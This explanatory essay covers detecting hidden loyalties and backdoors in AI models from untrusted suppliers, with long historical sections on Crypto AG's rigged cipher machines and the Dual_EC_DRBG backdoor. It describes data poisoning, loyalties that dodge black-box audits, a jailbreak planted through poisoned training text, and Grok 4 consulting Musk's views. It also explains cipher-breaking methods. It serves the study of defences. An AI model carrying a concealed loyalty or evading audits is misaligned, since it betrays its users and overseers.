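# Detecting hidden loyalties in AI models supplied by foreign or untrusted developers

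## What a hidden loyalty is and why a supplier is hard to check

A hidden loyalty is a product's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of someone other than its buyer or user. This other party, called the principal, may be a state, a company or a single person. The idea is older than AI. The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines to governments for decades. Researchers now study the same possibility in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, where they usually call it "secret loyalty". *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies the term to any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users.

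Suppose a ministry uses a model to summarise bids from foreign contractors, and the model describes bids from one country slightly more favourably. Each summary reads well on its own. To notice the bias, an official would have to already suspect that country, then compare hundreds of summaries with summaries of the same bids with the countries swapped. The ministry couldn't rely on the supplier's assurances, because the supplier is the party under suspicion.

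### Why nobody can read a model's aims off its weights

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a text, cut into short units called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless. A training program then feeds in text from websites, books and code, and compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this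 over trillions of tokens.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a system that continues text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model further in the same way, using example conversations and then the model's own attempts at tasks, which people or other programs score. The model's manner, its refusals and many of its habits come from post-training. Someone could instil a disposition at either stage without having to write it as a rule in the finished product.

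A hidden rule in ordinary software takes up lines of code that a patient reader can find. In an AI model, no single weight stands for a rule. Each weight contributes to many behaviours, each behaviour depends on a great many weights, and a person who opens the file sees a long table of decimals. In *AI Integrity*, a policy study of tampered AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give this as their main reason for thinking such tampering is harder to deal with than the traditional kind. They argue that security tools can flag a changed piece of code, whereas poisoned training examples become part of what the model has learned. Researchers have had some success interpreting weights, but no method produces a list of a model's aims.

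A checker can test only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model could receive. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just twenty tokens.

### How a hidden loyalty differs from a backdoor

A backdoor is a concealed feature that gives whoever knows of it access or influence that others lack. For example, Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers, allowed anyone who held one secret number to predict its output. In machine learning, the word usually means that a model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a word, a topic or a situation, and then does what an attacker trained it to do.

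Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, argues that research on standard backdoors applies only partly to hidden loyalties, because a hidden loyalty serves someone. A backdoor with a fixed trigger needs no information about anyone's interests, but a loyal model must in some form distinguish its principal from others and give that principal's interests special status. This helps the defender somewhat. A trigger could be almost any string of characters, whereas the states, companies and powerful individuals that a model might plausibly be rigged to serve form a list that Kwon calls "large but finite". An auditor can therefore test whether a model favours a particular government, though it takes many matched comparisons to tell steady favouritism from noise.

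A loyalty may also switch on in many situations. Some methods for finding backdoors look for the shortcut that a fixed trigger creates between one input pattern and one result. These methods may find no such pattern if a model acts on its loyalty whenever circumstances favour its principal.

The attacker can also train the model to pursue a general goal, instead of specifying its actions in advance, and let it work out how to serve that goal in each case. For example, the model might write a kinder summary or omit a warning. An auditor who looks for one known bad output will miss the rest.

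These are differences of degree. A loyalty can depend on a password, and Kwon grants that finding one like this begins with the same search for a trigger. A model at the other extreme schemes for its principal constantly, without being prompted. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency for this, but might acquire them in the near future. At the present pace of development, that judgement will soon be out of date. Narrower loyalties do not require that level of awareness and agency.

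Nobody yet knows how much training material a loyalty requires. Kwon cites work by Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of quite different sizes. Kwon expects a general loyalty to take considerably more, which would give anyone filtering the data more chances to catch it. But filtering may still miss it. Kwon describes an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues passed a fondness for the United Kingdom from one model to another through training text, even though they had filtered out every explicit reference to the country. Kwon points out that naming Britain as a favourite country is very different from working for the British government, and nobody has shown that the same method could produce that kind of loyalty.

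### Dishonest suppliers, outside tampering, bias and accident

Much of the writing on poisoned models is about outsiders poisoning an honest supplier's training data. Developers train on text from the open internet, where anyone can post. For example, Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users get around its safety restrictions.

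An outside attacker has to get something across a boundary that the supplier controls. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that the supplier can harden this boundary, and that an attacker who crosses it is likely to leave traces in logs, data and records of changes. An engineer who tampers without the employer's knowledge is also likely to leave traces, and the employer has the records and good reason to search them.

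When the supplier itself is dishonest, both advantages disappear. Nothing has to cross a boundary, and the company that rigs the model also chooses the training data, keeps the logs and writes the documentation that customers read. It can release an account of the training that omits the relevant part. The remaining protection is deterrence. According to the same essay, an attacker with capital and a reputation has something to lose. A company with millions of customers has plenty of both. It may also fail to produce the loyalty it intended, since developers cannot reliably train in even the aims they declare. But fear of exposure restrains a supplier only to the extent that exposure is likely, which depends on how good the checks are.

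Open bias differs from a hidden loyalty in that users can discover it by asking the model. A model that praises a ruling party or refuses to discuss a massacre may still do them real harm, but Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations reveal it fairly easily. The ICML position paper likewise sets aside overt loyalties, such as a directive in a developer's published specification, because regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle them. The distinction is not sharp, since few suppliers advertise their censorship, and a slant that is obvious on one famous subject may be hard to see on a hundred obscure ones. A workable criterion is whether ordinary use reveals the slant.

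Some harmful behaviour is accidental. A coding model may write insecure programs because it learned from insecure programs, without anyone standing to gain. A loyalty can also arise by accident. The essay on schemer motivations separates the origin of a disposition from its content, and gives several reasons why a model might come to favour its own maker without anyone intending it. For example, models have information about who built them, and their training text contains many characters who are loyal to their creators. No adversary would have worked to hide such a loyalty, but the essay adds that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, they will make deliberate ones easier to hide.

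### Grok 4

The best-known example from a commercial product involves an American supplier, Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users of its model Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a political question. The software developer Simon Willison bought a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The model answered "Israel", and the visible log of its reasoning showed one search for Musk's stance and another through his posts on X.

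The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, it gave a long comparison of both sides. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that, in the agency's own trial, Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions. One was about the New York mayoral election, where it wrote that a candidate's proposals might conflict with "Elon's vision".

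Willison doubted the simplest explanation, a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a supplier puts in front of every conversation), because Grok repeated its instructions on request and they did not mention Musk's views. His best guess was that the behaviour was unintended and that the model had inferred it from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation. The company wrote that when the model is asked for its opinion, it reasons that as an AI it has none and then searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model to rely on its own analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI also announced a fix to the underlying model.

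The ICML position paper uses the episode as evidence that the threat is real, and describes a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views on some sensitive questions. That description is rather stronger than what Willison and AFP saw. The loyalty, if it was one at all, was also poorly hidden, because anyone who opened the reasoning log could read the searches. But only the log revealed them. The one-word answer gave no sign of them, and when AFP asked the model whether it had instructions to consult Musk, it answered no, which was correct as far as anyone can tell but did not help expose the behavior. The company's explanation is plausible, but an outsider would need to see how xAI trained the model to confirm it.

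### What a checker may be able to see

How much a checker can establish depends largely on access, and access comes in a few typical forms.

| The checker has | This allows | This leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Sending prompts and comparing answers | Behaviour whose trigger the checker never happens to try |
| The weights | Running the model in isolation, retraining it, recording its internal activity | What the supplier trained it on, and why |
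| The training data | Searching for the examples that taught a behaviour | Whether the data are complete, and are the data that the supplier really used |
| The supplier's staff and records | Interviews, logs, contracts, ownership | Whatever people keep back or never wrote down |

A black-box audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also examines the weights or the internal activity, often with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read one property from that activity. A test's false positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags, matters as much as the share of compromised models it catches. Researchers try their methods on test models that they have deliberately given a hidden behaviour. The level of access can make a large difference. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could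 only ask the model questions seldom identified the loyalty, while monitoring the training data reliably picked out the poisoned samples.

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, though usually without the training data. The leading American models are mostly closed, so a customer can only send questions and read answers. The buyer of a closed American model therefore has less technical access than someone who downloads a Chinese one. However, an American court or regulator can compel an American company to produce records and witnesses, and a large customer can write inspection rights into a contract. It is much harder to compel or inspect a company in Hangzhou. This makes provenance, the record of where a product's parts came from and how they were made, the weak point of the open-weight trade.

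### How widely Western products use Chinese models

That trade is now large. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family passed 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million in 2026 for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Download counts overstate use, because one firm's servers may fetch the same file repeatedly. But *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers only about 1,500 main models and also counts derivatives and paid use, likewise finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled further ahead. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Alibaba's own figure is about twice that.

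The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. Chinese models took 89% of US companies' spending on open models, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). But open models are the smaller part of the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 69% of all business spending on AI. Qwen accounted for only 3% of the spending on open models. A likely reason is that many firms run it on their own or rented machines and pay Alibaba nothing.

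Some of the resulting products carry well-known Western names. Thomson Reuters built its document-review model on Qwen (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*), and the legal technology firm Harvey built one on Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into such use. They warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without mentioning its origin, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in its behaviour. Such wide use would leave many products exposed if a supplier were dishonest, but it is not evidence that any supplier is.

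Airbnb, one of the companies that the committees examined, runs adapted Qwen models on American servers, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, which the committees also examined, has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months. The committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that customer data will reach China, but it does not change what the developer trained into the weights. Both companies told the committees that they had no agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so neither has a contract that would let it ask to see how the models were made.

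## The Crypto AG cipher machines

Unlike Airbnb and DoorDash, the governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG had contracts with their supplier and possessed the machines, but this helped them very little. From 1970, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the firm, and many of its machines had a weakness that let the two agencies read customers' messages. The BND withdrew in 1993, and the CIA continued until 2018. A former employee told the Swiss police about most of this arrangement in 1977, but the public got proof only in 2020.

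### From a private understanding to a purchase

Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two researchers who advised the journalists behind the 2020 disclosures, traces the arrangement to two friends, Boris Hagelin and William Friedman. Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine. An American company built about 140,000 of these machines for the US Army. Friedman later became chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. After visiting Hagelin's factory in 1946, Friedman warned his superiors that better Hagelin machines would eventually make foreign messages much harder to break.

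In 1950 Friedman proposed a deal in which Hagelin would sell only "readable" machines, which American codebreakers could solve, and the CIA would control sales of his secure new model, the CX. Hagelin's side would get $700,000. An American committee refused because it did not trust him, but Hagelin behaved as if it had agreed. He passed on details of his customers and in 1952 sent Friedman a nearly finished prototype. The two sides renewed their understanding several times in the 1950s but never wrote it down. In 1953 Hagelin suggested that the NSA design the enciphering part of the machine.

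The Americans had only an unwritten understanding with Hagelin, which gave them loose control over his sales. In 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries that were not supposed to have them. Buying the company would give the Americans firmer control, and Hagelin wanted to retire. The German broadcaster DW reports that representatives of the CIA and the BND signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970. The two agencies bought the company for $5.75 million, each paying half.

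Crypto AG's new owners hid behind an ownership structure that Hagelin had already set up to save tax. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG, and a law firm there appeared to own the holding company, but the lawyers had signed the shares over on a form that left the new owner's name blank. The law firm would not discuss its clients with anyone who enquired. According to Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, three researchers at the University of Warwick, only a few people knew who the new owners were, and Crypto AG's employees were not among them. Sales staff could therefore vouch for the product in good faith. Customers did at least know which company made their machines, whereas the buyer of an AI product may not know who made the model inside it.

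### How a weak machine could pass for a strong one

Some of the early weakness came from how customers used the machines. Friedman considered Hagelin's mechanical designs secure in theory, but they were easy to break if a customer chose bad settings. Declassified papers indicate that the NSA wrote the operating manuals for some CX-52 machines so that customers would not use the machines' full strength.

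By the mid-1970s electronic circuits had mostly replaced the wheels. An electronic cipher machine turns a short secret key into a long series of zeros and ones, the key stream. It compares each bit of the message with the next bit of the key stream, and sends 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The recipient's machine has the same key and produces the same stream, so repeating the comparison restores the message. An eavesdropper who can work back from a stretch of the stream to the key can read everything else sent under that key. Eavesdroppers can often obtain such a stretch because diplomats begin messages with standard phrases, and comparing a correctly guessed phrase with the intercepted bits gives the key stream at that point.

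A careful buyer can record the key stream and check that it looks random. Ones and zeros should be equally common, each pair of bits should appear about as often as the others, and no pattern should repeat. A rigged design has to pass these tests and still be breakable by someone who has the circuit diagram. The NSA helped design Crypto AG's H-460, according to the magazine Coffee or Die, and the West German cipher office apparently supplied algorithms too. Little about the circuits is public, but a textbook design, not one of Crypto AG's, shows how a machine can meet both requirements.

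The design uses shift registers, as most electronic cipher machines of the period did. A shift register is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, the bits move along one place, the last bit becomes the output, and a fixed rule calculates a new bit to fill the empty cell. For example, a machine might have three registers, A, B and C, of about twenty cells each, whose starting contents are the key. The machine uses A's output bit when B's is 1 and C's when B's is 0. The resulting stream has as many ones as zeros and passes simple tests for randomness. Trying every key would take about 2^60 (a billion billion) attempts, far too many for computers in the 1970s.

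But the stream agrees with register A three quarters of the time. Half the time it simply is A's bit, and in the other half it is C's bit, which matches A's by chance every second time:

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

So the attacker can ignore B and C, try the million or so possible starting positions of A, and keep the one whose output agrees with the stream 75% of the time instead of 50%. The same method gives C, and B is then easy to find. This reduces the search from a billion billion attempts to a few million. Ordinary randomness tests miss the flaw because they compare the stream only with itself, and detecting the agreement requires comparing the stream with the output of a register inside the machine.

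*Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), a study that draws on unnamed Dutch intelligence sources, reports that European codebreakers commonly used correlation attacks on rigged machines. Academic researchers published the technique only in the late 1980s, so a foreign ministry testing its new machines in 1975 would probably not have known to look for it.

The most exact public figures concern another supplier, the Dutch electronics company Philips. It made a secure machine called the Aroflex for NATO, which did not allow it on the open market. Philips and the Dutch navy's codebreakers therefore designed a weakened commercial version, nicknamed Beroflex. To break its messages, they had to search 2^24 (about 16.8 million) systems of equations for one that had a solution. Each system had 150 equations in about 110 unknown bits, and with that many extra equations, a wrong system almost always contradicts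 itself. General-purpose computers of the time could not do this search, so Philips built a special chip that tested one system in 150 clock cycles. At a million cycles a second, the whole search took at most 150 × 2^24 / 10^6 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Almost no one else could break the machine. According to a leaked CIA history, even the NSA and the German cipher office had to buy the Dutch device to do it.

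### Different machines for different customers

Turkey, a NATO member, also approached Crypto AG for new equipment, and the firm's two owners quarrelled over whether to give an ally rigged machines. The Germans wanted to protect Turkey. According to Jacobs, the Americans then bypassed them and asked Philips, through the Dutch authority for communications security, for a special rigged Aroflex. Philips agreed. The authority did not tell the Dutch codebreakers, who were baffled when unfamiliar coded messages began coming from Turkey.

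Crypto AG also supplied more than one grade of machine. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's oversight delegation for the intelligence services (GPDel), distinguishes "strong" devices from "weak" ones, whose encryption an agency could break with realistic effort. The Swiss authorities received strong ones. An inspector who examined the Swiss government's own machines would therefore have found nothing wrong with them and learned nothing about the machines sent to Argentina or Iran.

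### Who read the messages

Estimates of the number of customers differ. Jacobs writes that more than a hundred countries bought compromised devices from the 1970s onwards, and that Crypto AG had 70 to 80% of the market outside the communist world. According to press reports on the leaked papers, about 130 states were customers and the operation affected about 100 of them. Dobson and colleagues give a lower figure, "over sixty". According to the CIA history, the operation at times accounted for more than 40% of everything the NSA decrypted by machine, and for 90% of the BND's reports on diplomatic traffic. Spyscape, citing Crypto Museum, reports that 19,000 Iranian messages were decrypted in 1988, or 80 to 90% of the country's total. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the firm, but several countries friendly to them did.

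Anyone who obtained the design could exploit a weakness like this, whereas some backdoors open only with a secret key. The BND passed the details of the rigged algorithms to Maximator, an alliance of European intelligence services. Denmark, Sweden and Germany had started it in 1976, the Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The members exchanged algorithms, but each had to work out how to break them itself. They knew how the machines worked but, according to a BND document that Jacobs quotes, did not know who owned the company.

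Jacobs's evidence for the Maximator alliance came from three independent informants in the Dutch intelligence community and several documents, including the covers of meeting booklets. Crypto Museum's *MAXIMATOR* adds that the German journalist Peter F. Müller later found a handwritten note about the alliance among the leaked BND papers. The members left Belgium out because it had little codebreaking capacity. Belgium bought weakened Crypto AG machines and replaced its diplomats' secure Aroflexes with Beroflexes. Both the Maximator countries and the English-speaking intelligence alliance could read its Crypto AG traffic.

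### A tip from the head of development

The earliest serious check began in 1977, when the firm's former head of research and development contacted the Swiss federal police through army officers he knew from his military service. He told them, correctly, that German and American intelligence organisations owned the company and that, on their orders, it built weak points into the machines it sold abroad.

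The police asked the army's signals office for help. In April 1979 the office recommended getting a suspect machine from abroad, which was sensible because machines in Swiss service would have been the wrong ones to test. No suitable foreign government could be found quickly, and in March 1980 the head of the police put off a criminal investigation. The office got access to a neighbouring country's machine only in 1982. A year later it concluded that it could not prove the accusation, but could not entirely rule out tampering either, because the machine's logic circuit did not match the description in the user manual.

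GPDel found no record of how the police responded. The signals office focused on machines used in Switzerland and had no staff left to look into possible espionage.

These examiners had the device, the manual and a witness who had told them what to look for, which is more than most auditors get. They probably failed because a mathematical weakness is harder to see than an extra part on a circuit board. To prove that a cipher is weak, someone generally has to break it or show how to, and even then the weakness may be an honest mistake. The mismatch with the manual could have been an error in the manual. A comparison with a strong machine of the same type would have been more informative, but nothing in the GPDel's account suggests the office made one.

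Switzerland did better with its own purchases. Its experts could inspect the machines and influence their design, and they found and repaired weaknesses in several types. All their inspections indicated that Crypto AG had never sold the Swiss government a weak device. But they had unusual help from the Swiss foreign intelligence service, which from the autumn of 1993 collected technical information about the algorithms in Crypto AG's weak export machines, later with American consent. The service wanted this information to read other countries' messages, but it was also useful for spotting weak algorithms in machines that Switzerland bought.

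### Argentina and Iran

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its navy and diplomats were using the HC550 and HC570, two Crypto AG machines that shared a rigged algorithm. Dutch codebreakers had been reading the traffic since before the war. British codebreakers at GCHQ had neglected Argentina. According to a source directly involved, a Dutch specialist travelled to Britain to explain how the machines worked. A BND officer instead credited the Americans with giving Britain the method. Jacobs suggests that GCHQ asked both the Dutch and the Americans for help, and the Dutch answered first.

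On 3 April 1982 the British MP Ted Rowlands revealed in the House of Commons that Britain was reading Argentine diplomatic messages. According to most accounts, this was when Argentina found out. Another story, told among Dutch intelligence people, is that the Argentines shot down a British pilot who was carrying information that could only have come from their coded messages.

The Argentines could not replace all their machines quickly, so they began changing keys every hour instead of every three days. This made the codebreakers' work much harder, because a statistical attack needs enough text under a single key, and an hour's traffic may be too little. The response was reasonable, but it left the rigged algorithm in place. Argentina knew only that the enemy was reading its messages. The cause could have been a stolen key, a careless operator, a spy or a compromised machine, and knowing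 what the enemy had read would not have shown which it was.

In August 1991 a hit team in France murdered Shapour Bakhtiar, Iran's last prime minister under the Shah, and it emerged that Western governments had read an Iranian message about the murder. In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of espionage. Bühler knew nothing about any weakness in the machines. The BND put up about $1 million in bail, he returned home in January 1993, and the firm dismissed him that spring.

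Iran may have reached the right conclusion from the wrong evidence. A Dutch source told Jacobs that Iran had sent the messages about Bakhtiar using a manual cipher, which several agencies broke, rather than Crypto AG machines. The evidence from Libya is also in doubt. In 1986 President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, and many people later took this as a clue that the machines were rigged. But the Dutch codebreakers never saw any Libyan traffic from Crypto AG equipment, though they did see some from another maker, Gretag. They had not intercepted the messages about the bombing, so they could not rule out that Libya had sent those using Crypto AG machines.

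Bühler's arrest nevertheless did more damage to the operation than any technical test. After the company dismissed him, he started talking to journalists. The CIA history calls the affair "the most serious security breach in the history of the program". The German government now considered the political risk too high and sold its share to the Americans.

### The police inquiry and the press

In March 1994, while Swiss media were pursuing Bühler's story, the federal police reopened the matter. By November they had questioned him again, along with twenty current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two witnesses could report alleged tampering, and the others had heard only rumours. The police also found hints that the firm sold encryption in two grades of quality. They tried to identify the owners, but could trace the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West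 German capital. They saw too little evidence to justify formal criminal proceedings, and without such proceedings they depended largely on what witnesses chose to tell them. In their final report, in May 1995, the police said they could not establish who owned Crypto AG.

The Swiss foreign intelligence service had already learned in the autumn of 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto AG. But when the police were investigating, the service told them it had no sign of foreign intelligence services behind the firm. The GPDel, the parliamentary body that oversees Swiss intelligence, concluded that the service had put its own access to intelligence and its relations with the Americans ahead of law enforcement, and that it had no authority to do so.

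In July 1997, at Crypto AG's request, the police sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive inquiry. A press release attributed to Crypto AG then cited the investigation as showing that the accusations were without foundation. In any audit whose results the supplier gets to describe, there is a risk that the supplier will present a failure to find tampering as evidence that there was none.

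Two police inquiries had lacked evidence that outsiders worked on the design of Crypto AG's machines, but reporters obtained it from former employees and an internal document. In December 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* published an investigation by Scott Shane and Tom Bowman, who had found the minutes of an August 1975 meeting at Motorola, an American electronics company that worked with Crypto AG. The minutes show that an NSA cryptographer was present while engineers discussed new machines. *Der Spiegel* published a similar story from Germany in 1996. Neither publication could prove who owned the firm. Crypto AG dismissed the accusations as "pure invention" and stayed in business for another two decades.

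### The leaked histories and what supports them

In February 2020, *The Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on a leaked CIA history of the operation and related BND papers. The CIA history is nearly a hundred pages long, and its account ends in 1995. The agency wrote it after 2000, with contributions from German officials.

The GPDel obtained its own copy from the Swiss intelligence service and had no doubt that the copy was genuine, but found many details about Switzerland vague and some demonstrably wrong. Jacobs adds that the people who wrote the CIA and BND histories were not close to the codebreaking, which may explain some errors and a tendency to claim too much credit. One BND text suggests that the operation may have decided the Falklands War, though officials writing the history of their own secret programme have a reason to believe it was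 important.

The GPDel had far better access than anyone before it. It questioned 32 current and former officials and could demand documents. The most useful documents were intelligence and police files in a converted army bunker, which the current head of the intelligence service first heard of more than a year into the job. The delegation thought it lucky that the files had survived, because the Swiss services had destroyed many other papers. For the years before 1970, the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, draws on Friedman's declassified papers, which are independent of the leak.

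| Claim | Support apart from the leaked histories |
|---|---|
| Hagelin and Friedman had an understanding in the 1950s | Friedman's declassified papers |
| American and German agencies owned the firm | Swiss intelligence files from 1993 on; the former development chief's statement of 1977; confirmation to ZDF by Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery |
| The firm sold weak and strong machines | Swiss files and Jacobs's Dutch sources |
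| The agencies paid $5.75 million and split the shares equally | Little that is public |
| The operation produced 40% of the NSA's machine decrypts and 90% of the BND's diplomatic reports | None that is public |
| In 1994 managers told a director, the Swiss politician Georg Stucky, who the owners were | Other files that the GPDel obtained; Stucky denied having known |

The central facts, that foreign intelligence agencies owned Crypto AG and that its machines were deliberately weakened, are therefore well established. The figures for how much traffic the agencies read are much less reliable, because they come from people who had reason to be proud of the operation and may have exaggerated its success.

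### Why customers kept buying

Crypto AG kept most of its business after Friedman's indiscretions, the Bühler affair and a newspaper series, partly because each clue had a possible innocent explanation, as Argentina's experience shows. Replacing a country's cipher machines was also expensive and slow, and every embassy had to switch at the same time or lose contact with the others.

Customers who wanted to leave Crypto AG had few safe alternatives. Jacobs writes that only a handful of companies sold such equipment on the world market, and that Western intelligence services controlled most of them. A fact sheet that the GPDel received in 2007 also stated that many manufacturers deliberately weakened machines for certain customers, and that American and allied agencies were responsible. A government that switched from Crypto AG to a Beroflex would have gained nothing. Swiss neutrality made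 staying easier, since a buyer in Cairo or Jakarta had no obvious reason to suspect a firm near Zug of working for Washington.

Expertise was even scarcer. The GPDel considers a state's ability to check its own ciphers inseparable from its ability to break other people's. This seems right for machines of this kind, and it meant that the governments most capable of finding the weakness were those with good codebreakers, which had more to gain by keeping quiet while others went on using the machines. Neither the Maximator countries nor the Swiss foreign intelligence service warned the customers. A rival power would not have had much reason to warn them either. According to ZDF, the Soviet and East German services were also reading Turkish diplomatic messages in the 1980s, though Turkey used machines from several makers.

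The GPDel recommended that Switzerland keep its own cryptographic experts and buy only from suppliers that develop and build their machines in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. The ownership test would have excluded Crypto AG only if someone had been able to establish who owned it. Manufacture in Switzerland did not guarantee security, since the delegation also found that another Swiss company had sold insecure machines to the federal administration, including the intelligence services, and to two large firms. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), SRF identified this company as Omnisec and named the bank UBS as one of its other customers.

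## The Dual_EC_DRBG random number standard

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a method for generating random numbers that probably had a backdoor, although its design was fully public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised it in 2006 and withdrew it in 2014. The NSA supplied the method together with two constants. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number for predicting the generator's output. Nobody else can calculate that number, or tell from the generator whether anyone has it. By contrast, codebreakers who obtained the design of a rigged Crypto AG machine could work out how to read its messages.

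### What a random number generator does for encryption

A cipher protects a message only if an eavesdropper can't guess the key, so computers make keys from random numbers. A computer can collect only a little real randomness from unpredictable physical events, such as the exact timing of keystrokes, so a program called a pseudorandom number generator stretches this seed into as many bits as the computer needs. The generator keeps an internal number, called the state, and updates it at every step. The program is fixed and usually public, so anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output until the computer adds fresh randomness.

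Some of the generator's output is also public. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website using the TLS protocol, the server sends it some random numbers unencrypted to make each connection different. The server then uses more numbers from the same generator to make the secret key. Eavesdroppers who can work out the generator's internal state from the public numbers can calculate the key, however strong the cipher is. They can also record a connection now and decrypt it years later.

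### The published mathematics

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, here the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. Two points on the curve can be added to get a third, and adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can calculate sQ quickly by repeated doubling, even when s has nearly eighty digits. But on P-256, the curve that most versions of Dual EC used, the best known methods for finding s from Q and sQ take about 2^128 steps, far more than any computer can perform.

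The standard specifies two points on the curve, P and Q. The state s is a 256-bit number. If x(A) means the x-coordinate of the point A, then one round of the generator, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) set it out in *Dual EC*, consists of two calculations:

new state: s₁ = x(s₀P)

output: r₁ = x(s₁Q)

The generator drops the first 16 bits of r₁ and outputs the remaining 240 bits (30 bytes). The next round computes s₂ = x(s₁P) and r₂ = x(s₂Q), and so on.

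An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of the x-coordinate of s₁Q. The next state is the x-coordinate of s₁P. For most people there is no way to get from one to the other. But suppose that P = dQ, and that the eavesdropper knows d. Then

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

and a single multiplication turns the output into the next state.

The 16 missing bits leave only 2^16 = 65,536 candidates for the full x-coordinate. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) explains how the attacker narrows them down. About half the candidates drop out because no point on the curve has that x-coordinate. Each of the others belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), which lead to the same next state, so the attacker needs to try only one of them. That leaves about 32,768 possibilities. For each, the attacker calculates the next state and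 the output it would produce, and keeps the one whose output matches what the generator produced next.

A toy version with no dropped bits can be checked by hand. Take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1) and d = 7, so P = 7Q = (0, 6). If the state is 3, the output is x(3Q) = 10. An eavesdropper who knows d finds a point whose x-coordinate is 10, such as (10, 6), and multiplies it by 7 to get (6, 3). The next state is therefore 6, and the next output will be x(6Q) = 16. Anyone could find d on a curve this small by trying every number up to 18, but on P-256 only someone who helped choose the points could know it.

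### Why tests of the output cannot settle the matter

The generator never uses d. Its output depends only on the seed, P and Q. Suppose two engineers build generators with the same P and Q, and one keeps d while the other destroys it. The generators will produce identical bits from identical seeds, so no statistical test can tell them apart. Reading the source code doesn't help either, because it contains P and Q but not d.

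The constants also don't reveal whether there is a back door, which depends on whether a person or agency knows d, the number that links P and Q. As Shumow and Ferguson noted in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, the number of points on the curve is prime, so such a number exists for any choice of P and Q. If an engineer picks d at random and calculates Q from it, Q is just as random as a point picked honestly.

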